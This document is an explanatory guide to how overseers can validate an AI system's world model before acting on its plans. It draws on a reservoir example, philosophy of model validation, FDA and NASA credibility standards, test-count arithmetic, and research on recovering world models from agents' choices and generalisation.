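# How to validate an AI's world model before trusting plans built on it

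## What a world model is and what validating one means

A world model is whatever a system uses to predict how its environment will change, especially in response to the system's own actions. The environment may be a kitchen, a computer network or a national economy. An AI that plans uses a search procedure, called the planner, to try out courses of action on the model and pick the one with the best predicted result. The plan can fail even when everyone endorses the AI's goal, because the world may not respond as the model predicts. Validating a world model means checking that it matches the real world well enough for a stated use. This is the responsibility of an overseer, the person or body that must decide whether anyone may act on the plan.

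The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives and act on the best of them, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. Early AI programs used hand-built models of toy worlds, which did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on explicit models. Neural networks revived the idea because they can learn a model from data. The term is now widely used, but *World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no accepted definition. A planner needs a predictive world model, which forecasts future states given an action. The survey proposes distinguishing such models from generative simulators, which produce realistic sights and sounds but need not support control.

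### How a planner uses a world model

In its simplest form, a world model is a conditional probability, p(next state | state, action). Given the current state of the environment and an action, it assigns a probability to each possible next state.

In an invented example, a reservoir is 90% full and a storm is due tonight. The operator can hold the water or release some of it. A release would waste $30,000 worth of water, and an overflow would do $1 million of damage. For each action, the planner uses the world model to estimate the probability of an overflow, then calculates the expected cost.

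| Action | Predicted probability of overflow | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 2% | $20,000 |
| Release | 0.1% | $31,000 |

The planner recommends holding. But if the true probability of an overflow after holding is 5%, holding costs $50,000 on average and the recommendation is wrong. Releasing becomes the better choice above 3.1%, so an error of little more than one percentage point can reverse the decision. An error in the predicted probability of an overflow after a release matters much less. If the true probability were 0.5%, five times the predicted figure, releasing would cost $35,000 on average and holding would still look better.

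Real plans run over many steps. The planner feeds each predicted state back into the model as the starting point for the next action, so errors can build up. The number of possible plans also grows quickly. An operator who chooses between holding and releasing every hour for a day has 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible plans, so planners usually search only a sample.

A system also rarely sees the whole state. The reservoir's gauge shows the water level but not how wet the soil is upstream, so two nights with the same reading can carry different risks. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore uses the history of observations and actions in place of the true state in the practical version of the model. The model has to estimate anything that history leaves out.

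### The forms world models take now

The easiest kind of world model to identify is a separate learned model of how things move and change. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of these for robots, developed at Meta. One network turns camera images into lists of numbers, called features. A second network, with up to 8 billion parameters, takes the features, the robot's position and an action, and predicts the features of the next frame. The user sets a task by supplying a picture of the finished result. The planner samples many action sequences, runs each through the predictor, keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the picture, and samples new ones near them.

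The team ran more than 50,000 trials on real and simulated robots. Models with lower prediction error on held-out data also planned better, an encouraging sign for judging models without expensive trials. But the tasks were simple ones such as reaching, grasping and lifting, where a failure does little harm and the robot can try again. RoboJEPA also predicts a single future for each action sequence, without probabilities, so an overseer can't tell directly from its output how far to trust a prediction.

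Some systems use a world model only during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 by trial and error inside a learned model of the video game Minecraft. The agent then obtained diamonds in the game, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without having practised in the game itself. Such an agent may never use the model again after training. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that it can retain biases from its imagined experience, so its overseer still has reason to examine the model.

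Interactive video generators produce video of a scene and respond to the user as it plays. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that Google's Genie 4, from October 2026, can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists limitations that matter for planning: objects can shift or drift as a session continues, interactions among several independent agents remain hard to model, and the system cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.

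Wrong physics is harder for a viewer to spot than a vanishing chair. In 2025 Hafner and colleagues judged that models of the Genie 3 generation still had difficulty with the precise physics of objects in contact. Genie 4 simulates collisions and airflow more realistically, but a realistic video of a glass surviving a fall is weak evidence that a real glass would survive it. Wang and colleagues note more generally that visual realism can hide errors of cause and effect.

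Language models, and the agents that companies build from them, may contain an implicit world model. Such a model is spread through the trained network, with no separate component, and shows only in the network's behaviour. Zhu explains why one might arise. Suppose a developer writes an agent's history as alternating observations and actions, and trains a network to predict the next item. The network has to learn which action tends to follow a situation and which observation tends to follow an action. The second is equivalent to learning p(next state | state, action). Ordinary text contains many such sequences, since people constantly write down what they did and what happened next. Whether these models contain a world model matters in practice because researchers have begun to use general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude to control robots.

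Researchers disagree about how coherent these implicit models are. The Quanta Magazine article, from September 2025, describes a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. It gave nearly perfect routes between any two points, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. This suggests that it had learned a patchwork of local rules rather than a consistent map. The article presents this as typical of generative AI, but Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and others have argued that language models contain something like Craik's small-scale model. We can't determine what the far stronger systems of late 2026 contain from one system trained for one task. But the Manhattan result shows that a model can perform almost perfectly under ordinary conditions and still have a defect that becomes apparent when conditions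 change slightly.

### Verification, validation and calibration

Verification checks whether a model or program meets its specification. An engineer verifies the reservoir program by confirming that it adds inflow and subtracts outflow correctly, perhaps by comparing its output with a case simple enough to solve on paper. Validation compares the model with the world, in this case by checking whether reservoirs in that condition overflowed about as often as the model predicted. A program can pass verification and fail validation, because it may correctly compute a mistaken theory.

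Engineers can verify the code that trains and runs a learned model, but nobody wrote a specification for what its billions of parameters should jointly compute, so engineers have to rely mostly on validation.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the nights on which the model gives a 2% chance of overflow, about 2 in 100 should end in one. This is worth having, but it is not enough for choosing between actions. Suppose that reservoirs overflow on 1% of stormy nights overall. A model that gives 1% every night, whatever the operator does, is perfectly calibrated and useless for deciding whether to release water. (Earth scientists also use "calibration" for something else, the tuning of a model's parameters until its output fits past observations. A model that has gone through this kind of calibration may still give badly wrong probabilities.)

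Average accuracy has a similar weakness, because a model can predict most of what a camera will record and still miss the one feature the choice of action depends on. Zhu adds that small errors in the situations an agent enters may do more damage than large errors elsewhere.

### Why tests confirm a model only by degrees

The best-known sceptical account of validation comes from the earth sciences. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system, if those words mean showing that the model is true. They had in mind models of groundwater and rock chemistry, including those used to assess a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

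Their argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, everything that affects the result is already specified. In an open system, something outside the description can always change the result. They give the example of a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her statement was sincere but incomplete. Models of nature are open in the same way, because modellers never have complete input data, they average over detail finer than the model's scale, and the measurements they use for testing also depend on assumptions.

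When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the central theory or in any of the extra assumptions the modellers needed to make the model run, and often nobody can tell which. A correct prediction is even harder to interpret, because quite different models can produce the same output, and two errors within one model can cancel each other out. Concluding from a correct prediction that the model is true is a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent.

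Tuning also makes a model harder to validate. Some hydrologists divide their data in two, tune the model on the first part and test it on the second. Oreskes and colleagues observed that the model almost always needs more adjustment at the second stage, so the test data become tuning data too. They also cited a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with later events. None of the models had predicted accurately, typically because the modellers had either misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate a change in it. Five studies from one field cannot give a general failure rate, but they do show that a model can fit past data well and still predict poorly.

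A model can still be confirmed to varying degrees. Each successful prediction makes it more likely that the model's basic conception is sound, and varied tests support it better than repeating the same test. Oreskes and colleagues therefore thought it useful to test a model even under conditions unlike those it was meant for, because failures there help show its limits. They thought the same restrictions probably apply to many models in biology, economics and artificial intelligence.

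Not everyone accepted their conclusion. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecological modellers called validation essential, some called it impossible, and others held that a test can only invalidate a model. Much of this disagreement is about what "validation" means. Oreskes and colleagues apply a standard of proof that, as they acknowledge, no empirical claim can meet. The claim that a bridge will hold fails it too, yet people reasonably cross bridges, so their argument gives no special reason to distrust models. It does rule out treating validation as permanent or as carrying over from one use to another. Validation in the practical sense therefore always refers to a stated use, a standard that philosophers of science call adequacy for purpose.

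Within those limits, an overseer can still learn a good deal by testing a model's predictions. If a prediction fails, something in the model or its inputs is wrong. The overseer can use a run of successful predictions to measure the model's error for a particular quantity over a known range of conditions, and to compare that error with that of a rival model or a simple rule of thumb.

Suppose the records contain 400 stormy nights on which operators held the water at 90% full, and the reservoir overflowed on 8 of them. That is 2%, which matches the model's prediction. But with so few overflows, the data fit any true rate from about 1% to about 4%. The best decision changes at 3.1%, so the records support the model but don't settle the choice. They are even weaker evidence if tonight's storm is twice as heavy as any of the 400.

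### Climate and epidemic models as precedents

Climate and epidemic modellers have worked under these conditions for decades. The stakes are high, the events they care about happen once or rarely, and the future may not resemble the past. Unlike weather forecasters, who can check their predictions every day, scientists who project the climate of 2100 cannot wait for the outcome. A new pathogen may spread in ways that earlier outbreaks did not, and people change their behaviour as it spreads.

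The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* gives an example of the problem. Modellers may tune a climate model on data from a world in which ice covers the Arctic Ocean. Once the ice has melted, different processes take over, and the earlier fit offers little assurance that the model is still accurate. A high-stakes AI plan can raise the same difficulty whenever it would create conditions the training data doesn't cover. Climate projections are also similar in form to a planner's forecasts. They are predictions conditional on a scenario, such as a given path of greenhouse gas emissions, and both describe what would follow if people took a certain course.

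The comparison with climate models fails in two ways. One is that climate modellers write their models down, so other scientists can read the equations for the flow of heat and water vapour and run the ocean and atmosphere modules separately. Even with these advantages, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses some philosophers who doubt that anyone can trace a complex climate model's failures to particular parts. An AI's world model may have no readable equations or separable parts, and if it is implicit, the overseer must first find a way to get predictions out of it.

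The other difference is that climate modellers run a modest number of emissions scenarios, which people choose for reasons unrelated to the model's errors. A planner may instead run thousands of candidate plans and keep the one with the best predicted outcome. That plan may rank first because it is good or because the model is too optimistic about it, and Wang and colleagues warn that optimisation can favour plans the model overrates. A model that is right about nearly every plan can therefore still be wrong about the one that reaches the overseer.

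## Stating the decision and how good the model must be for it

Validation always refers to a stated use, so before anyone tests the model, the overseer writes down the decision and the reference plan, which is what people would do without the AI's proposal. The overseer also records the quantities the choice depends on, the period over which consequences count, the harm if the model is wrong, and the error that would change the choice.

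In the reservoir example, suppose the operators have a standing rule to release water before any storm when the reservoir is more than 85% full. Releasing is then the reference plan, and the AI's proposal to hold the water instead needs a justification.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Hold or release water tonight |
| Reference plan | Release, under the standing rule |
| Quantities that matter | Probability of overflow after holding, and after releasing |
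| Time horizon | Three days, until the storm water has passed |
| Harm if the model is wrong | $1 million of damage from an overflow |
| Error that changes the choice | A true probability of overflow after holding above 3.1%, against the predicted 2% |

The last entry follows from the others. Let L be the damage from an overflow, C the value of the released water, and p and q the probabilities of an overflow after holding and after releasing. Holding costs pL on average and releasing costs C + qL, so holding is cheaper only when p is below C/L + q, which here is 3% + 0.1% = 3.1%.

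The limit depends on the entries. If a town lay below the dam and an overflow would do $10 million of damage, the limit would fall to 0.4%, and the model's forecast of 2% would be a reason to release water. If the horizon extended into a dry summer, when the same water would be worth $60,000, the limit would rise to 6.1%. So nobody can say how accurate the model must be until the overseer has decided which harms to count and over what period.

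The record also shows which errors to look for. Underestimating the risk of holding could lead to a flood, while overestimating it would at worst waste some water. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, contrasted this decision-theoretic approach with the habit of scoring every model, whatever its use, by how closely its simulated history correlates with the real one.

### Adequacy for purpose

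The philosopher Wendy Parker developed the view behind this procedure. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she begins by disagreeing with Oreskes and colleagues, who had allowed that successful predictions confirm a model by degrees. Parker thinks even this idea can mislead, because modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false. People who think successful predictions confirm the whole model may then trust outputs that its simplifications make unreliable. She proposes that evaluators instead test the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

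She defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it then achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose, and how likely they must be can depend on the stakes. Her example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. The model is adequate for a type of use if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, working with it in their usual way, would very likely be right about whether the water will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours.

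An overseer judging a single high-stakes plan wants to know whether the model is good enough for that plan, but will find out only after people have acted on it. Any evidence available beforehand is about how well the model works for a type of use, so the overseer also needs reasons to think the plan belongs to that type.

Parker counts the users, their method and the circumstances as part of a type of use, so a model's adequacy depends on more than its resemblance to the world. For instance, a simplification in a forecasting model may amplify errors in the starting data, yet the same model may do well with a better method of estimating those data. When an AI makes the plan, its search is part of the method. An engineer may have found the reservoir model reliable for comparing two options, but that is weak evidence that it will be reliable when a planner searches 17 million.

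Parker describes how Haasnoot and colleagues evaluated a model of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands, which they had built to screen and rank water policies through the end of this century. They could not test it directly, since at most one of their climate scenarios will happen. So they ran the model on past years and checked whether one of its modules correctly placed key lakes above or below the water level at which serious damage begins. They also checked that the model ran fast enough to compare many policies, and that changes to simulated dikes reduced flood damage by amounts that experts and local interests found plausible.

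The lake test is close to what the reservoir record requires, because it concerns a threshold that matters to the decision. The plausibility test is weaker, since the experts may share the model's mistakes. Parker also observes that the team never explained why passing these checks was enough.

A long record of success doesn't by itself show that a model is good enough for a new decision. Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker point out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling* that even impressive past results may be weak evidence that a model suits a new purpose if that purpose depends on different physical processes or on finer detail.

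### Purposes that almost any model could serve

One objection is that this standard is empty, because anyone can make a model adequate by choosing an undemanding purpose. For example, a model that always puts the chance of overflow at 1% could be adequate to "inform discussion of flood risk". *Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, which mainly uses military combat models as its example, describes six legitimate uses for which a model may be adequate even if nobody has tested it against reality. In one of them, the modellers depart from reality on purpose.

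When evaluators can't tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, Parker suggests that they consider an easier one. For example, climate modellers might ask whether their models show what could happen, instead of whether they predict it to within a stated margin. This is sensible as long as the decision changes too, but the advice could be misused to justify the original decision. A model that shows only that an overflow is possible can't support a plan that depends on the probability of overflow being below 3.1%.

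The objection is right that adequacy for purpose doesn't tell anyone which purposes to choose. The decision record has to do that. The overseer should pick a purpose that the model must serve for the plan to be justified. For the reservoir, the model must correctly estimate whether the probability of overflow after holding is below 3.1% for storms of tonight's size. The model that always gives 1% would fail whenever a storm pushed the true probability above that limit. The overseer also needs to decide on the purpose before seeing any test results, when there is less temptation to lower the standard.

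Another way to loosen the standard is to ask only for the best model available. Smith (2011) rejected this in *Scientific Support for Climate Policy*, arguing that such a model is irrelevant if it is not adequate for the purpose.

In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses a case from microbiome research to argue that when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use them, adequacy for purpose may stop being a good way to evaluate the result. A company that trains a general-purpose world model is in a similar position, because it can't foresee every plan customers will build on the model. Much of the evaluation therefore falls to whoever oversees each use.

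### How credibility standards scale evidence to stakes

Engineers and regulators have turned these ideas into procedures. One of the most influential is ASME V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote for physics-based models of medical devices. Its users state the question and the model's role in answering it, rate the risk of relying on the model, and set goals for the evidence in proportion to that risk. They then gather the evidence and judge whether it meets the goals.

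The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drew on the standard's main concepts for AI models that supply evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps:

1. Define the question the model will address.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and scope and any other evidence that will bear on the question.
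3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Model risk combines two ratings: model influence, which is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision would be. The higher the model risk, the more evidence the FDA expects and the stricter the performance criteria.

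The agency gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and earlier trials monitored every participant as an inpatient for 24 hours. The company now wants an AI model to pick out low-risk participants who can go home. The model alone would decide, and a mistake could kill someone, so the model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, and so is the model risk. In the other example, an AI system checks images of vials for the correct volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

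An overseer can do the same with an AI's plan by finding evidence that is independent of the model. A second network trained on the same records would add much less than a physical measurement. Cross-checking doesn't reduce the decision consequence, because the FDA rates that regardless of how anyone uses the model. To reduce it, the overseer has to change the decision itself.

NASA wrote its own standard, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, engineers had assessed a foam strike on the wing with a model whose test data came from debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. NASA issued the standard in 2008 and revised it in 2016 and 2024. Staff who follow it rate how serious the decision's consequences could be and how much the model influences the decision. They also grade the work from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, such as validation,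 input quality and the robustness of the results, and report the grades to the decision maker.

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles let a manufacturer submit simulation results as evidence if it shows that its simulation tools are credible. The manufacturer describes the tools and their limits, verifies the software, compares simulated results with physical tests, and estimates the remaining uncertainty. UN guidelines on automated driving are similar and include fitness for purpose among the properties an assessor should examine.

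All these procedures require more evidence when more is at stake, but they leave the amount largely to judgement. The FDA's two examples stop at the third step, before the decision about how much evidence a high-risk model needs.

The FDA's guidance was also still a draft in mid-2026, according to its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and even a final version would not bind companies. In January the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten joint principles that also take a risk-based approach (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). The FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer have since left. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) wrote in July that the turnover had made the pace of the agency's AI work uncertain, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority.

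### Benchmarks and independent evaluation

In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a July 2026 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Zhang, Wald and colleagues concluded that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. An early benchmark, VBench, measures the visual quality of generated video but not whether the scenes obey physical laws. Newer ones test physical common sense, and WorldArena also measures how useful a model is for training, testing and planning robot behaviour. But a model can score well and still reason poorly about physics or fail when conditions change.

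The brief reviews benchmarks without running them, so its conclusion is an expert judgement, but it fits Parker's view. A benchmark has its own tasks and methods, so a good score is only indirect evidence about a decision that involves different ones. In the RoboJEPA trials, models with lower prediction error also planned better, which suggests that a general measure can still be informative when the tests resemble the use.

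Zhang and colleagues also argue that safeguards should depend on how people use a system, not on its model class. They distinguish systems that render scenes, simulate how things behave, and choose actions, but single networks increasingly do all three. Developers could therefore easily game or outgrow a legal threshold written for one class. Under their approach, an artist could judge a model by how convincing its pictures look, while a city planning its infrastructure would need evidence that the geometry and physics are correct. This would cost developers more, because one certification couldn't cover every use of a model.

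Their case for independent evaluation starts from a public agency that wants to buy a self-driving shuttle. The agency needs to know how the shuttle behaves in rare and dangerous situations, and simulation is often the only practical way to test many of them. But the most useful simulator often belongs to the vendor, who knows the shuttle's sensors and weaknesses. The agency may then be unable to tell a robust shuttle from one that does well only under conditions the vendor chose. The authors want outsiders both to run the tests and to set the conditions. (One of them, Fei-Fei Li, heads the world-model company World Labs, and the institute has received money from Nvidia and Google. The authors say that they kept full control of the work.)

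They also warn that training and testing a system in the same learned model can hide the model's errors. If the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast, and it will still score well in testing because the simulated road has the same error. Until better methods exist, they want regulators to keep requiring rigorous field tests.

### How many tests a failure limit needs

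Suppose that an overseer will accept a plan only if its chance of serious failure is below 1 in 1,000. Some simple arithmetic shows how much evidence that takes. If each test fails with probability p and the tests are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

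If the true rate were higher than this bound, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 300 it could be as high as about 1%. Showing that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total rises to about 4,700.

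The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the conditions of use and that someone would notice every failure. It also depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests come from 50 reservoirs in each of 60 storms. If the reservoirs in a given storm tend to all overflow or all hold, the overseer has closer to 60 independent tests, and the bound is about 5%.

Simulated tests take little effort to run, but they cannot remove an error in the simulator. Suppose the car in the Stanford example skids on 1 in 100 wet bends, but the skid rate in the model is 1 in 10,000. The car would then get through 3,000 simulated bends without a skid about 74% of the time. After such a run, the rule would give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the true rate, because the bound would apply only to the simulated road.

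### Decisions that happen only once

A car company can collect thousands of real wet bends, but a government deciding whether to let an AI reorganise its electricity grid has no comparable supply of past cases. Even if such a decision came up every month, collecting 3,000 cases would take 250 years, and the grid would change many times in that period. The overseer could include other countries and other kinds of infrastructure, but the wider the search, the less the cases would resemble the decision at hand. Sometimes a direct test would require a disaster. As Parker notes, nobody wants to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to learn whether a model of radioactive dispersal works.

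Testing the parts of a plan separately helps somewhat. Engineers can collect thousands of observations of how quickly a transformer heats up or how long a repair crew takes to arrive. But suppose the plan fails if any one of ten such predictions fails. To keep the total risk below 1 in 1,000, the overseer could limit the risk from each part to 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 tests per part. None of those tests would cover failures caused by interactions between the parts.

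An overseer who insisted on this proof would therefore have to reject every one-off plan. That might include the reference plan, since keeping the old grid also carries a risk that nobody has measured to 1 in 1,000. The overseer can instead use indirect evidence, admit how much uncertainty remains, and change the decision so that less depends on the model. For example, the government might try the plan in one district first. If a failure there would do a tenth of the harm, the same expected loss would allow a limit of 1 in 100, which takes about 300 tests to check. The trial would also produce a real outcome to compare with the model's prediction, though one district may not show problems that appear only when the whole grid changes.

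## Getting testable predictions out of an AI's internal model

The reservoir record requires the probability of an overflow within three days if the operators hold the water tonight. If the system has a separate world model, an engineer can get this directly by feeding the predictor a state and an action and recording the output. When the model is implicit, the overseer has to obtain the prediction some other way. The prediction should specify a quantity, an action, a period and, where possible, a probability, so that later events can provide evidence against it.

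| Route | What the overseer does | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Requests a forecast for each possible action | Conversation | The plan may not rely on the stated number |
| Infer from choices | Offers alternative goals and records which one the AI pursues | Freedom to set goals | Assumes that the AI chooses consistently |
| Study generalisation | Trains the system on small new tasks and examines how it extrapolates | Usually the ability to retrain it | The overseer must already have a candidate model in mind |
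| Read internal states | Decodes facts from the network's internal activity | The network's internals | The system may not use those facts |

Asking the AI for a forecast takes the least effort and gives an answer in the form needed for the decision. But a language model produces its forecast and its plan in answer to separate questions, and the two may be based on different estimates. The other methods are useful partly as checks on what the AI states.

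### Inferring the model from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, an observer can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment from its choices alone. We make a similar inference when we see someone carrying an umbrella under a clear sky and conclude that they probably expect rain.

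The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and always picks the same action given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. Competence means that for every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is the failure rate. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's internal design or training.

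Suppose an observer wants the probability p that the reservoir overflows when a storm arrives and the operators hold the water. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fix a number of trials, say 100, and a count k, starting low.
2. Give the agent a goal that it can meet in two incompatible ways. It can begin with action A and then get at most k overflows in 100 trials, or begin with action B and then get more than k. Between trials it returns to the starting state.
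3. Record the agent's first action, which shows which way it has chosen. Nobody needs to run the trials.
4. Raise k by one and repeat until the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k".
5. Divide the value of k at the switch by the number of trials.

A competent agent switches near the median number of overflows. If p is 2%, the chance of at most one overflow in 100 trials is 40%, and the chance of at most two is 68%. The agent therefore switches at k = 2, which gives an estimate of 2% for p. The published algorithm subtracts a half from k first, which gives 1.5%. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at k = 1 instead, because the 40% chance of at most one overflow is more than half the 60% chance of more than one.

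Richens and colleagues proved that the error of the estimate p̂ is at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Each trial adds two subgoals and the opening action adds one, so 100 trials need a goal of depth 201. For a true probability of 2%, the bound in percentage points is:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 2,001 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
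| 20,001 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Goal depth can make up for poor performance. An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best achievable success rate on goals of depth 2,001 reveals as much as a perfect agent on goals of depth 201. For highly competent agents that can handle deep goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the true probability is 0.1%, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is 0.3 percentage points, three times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent without having learned how likely a rare disaster is. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model. Even perfect choices on such goals put no bound on any transition probability, because they are compatible with a world in which every action has the same effects.

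### Whose model the procedure recovers

The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world, and its procedure recovers the real world's probabilities. But an overseer who already knew that the AI would succeed at nearly every goal would have little reason to check its model. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that assumes only that the agent's choices are close to the best ones according to its own model, whether or not that model is right. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, with the same bound, and the overseer can compare that model with real records.

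The team tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 10, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.17 for the least experienced agents and 0.07 for the most experienced. With goals of depth 600, the errors were 0.16 and 0.03. Deeper goals barely reduced the error for the least experienced agents, presumably because most of what remained was in the agents' own models. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, these agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the team hid from the procedure. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to exist, but not how well it would work on a large network whose model is implicit.

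Real AI systems also act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent could reach one half by tossing a coin between the two alternatives every time, which would reveal nothing. The error still shrinks as 1/√n, but with larger constants.

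The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. Its goals refer to the true state, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Moving at random is also optimal, because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could pursue them perfectly without knowing the underlying probabilities. For instance, an AI that sees only the reservoir's gauge might meet every goal about gauge readings without having learned how wet soil affects a flood.

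Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents, and that the error then shrinks faster, as log n/n. One such goal gives the agent a choice between an overflow in a single storm, which has probability p, and no overflow in m storms in a row, which has probability (1 − p)ᵐ. When p is 3.1%, the limit in the decision record, the two are equally likely at m = 110. An AI should then prefer the run of 110 storms if its model puts the risk below 3.1%, and the single overflow if its model puts the risk higher. If it prefers the single overflow but plans to hold the water, its choice conflicts with its plan.

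A language model may just calculate the answer to this question from the forecast it has already stated. Choices it makes during real tasks are better evidence, but they may cover only part of its model. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) points out that methods for fitting a single global model usually don't show which transitions an agent's behaviour constrains, or which ones its plans depend on.

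### Studying how a system generalises

An evaluator can also teach the system something new and see how it extrapolates from it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built such a test, called the inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. A learner's inductive bias is the way it tends to extrapolate when the data allow many ways.

The evaluator starts with a candidate world model that assigns every input to a state. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The evaluator then invents many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, and fine-tunes a copy of the system on each one, which means training it a little further. If the system organises its knowledge around those states, its predictions for new inputs should follow them. When there are finitely many states and the answers are yes or no, two measures capture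 this:

- **Respecting state (R-IB)** is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction.
- **Distinguishing state (D-IB)** is one minus the probability that two inputs in different states get the same prediction.

Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores for respecting state and for distinguishing between states so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. An evaluator needs both scores, because a system that answers "yes" to everything respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between any states.

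For continuous quantities, the team applied a related measure to planets. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It predicted positions almost perfectly in solar systems outside its training data, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They fine-tuned copies of it on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different states.

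Next they fine-tuned the network on forces. Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits, to summarise the network's predictions of the force's strength. Five samples produced five different nonsensical formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which omits distance. The network's near-perfect orbit predictions had not revealed these failures. The task was feasible, since a simple nearest-neighbour method with access to the true states recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

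In the Othello tests, five types of network chose legal moves more than 99% of the time, yet the transformer scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. The networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves, which suggests they had learned to track legal next moves. This was enough for the task they had trained on, but not for questions about the whole board.

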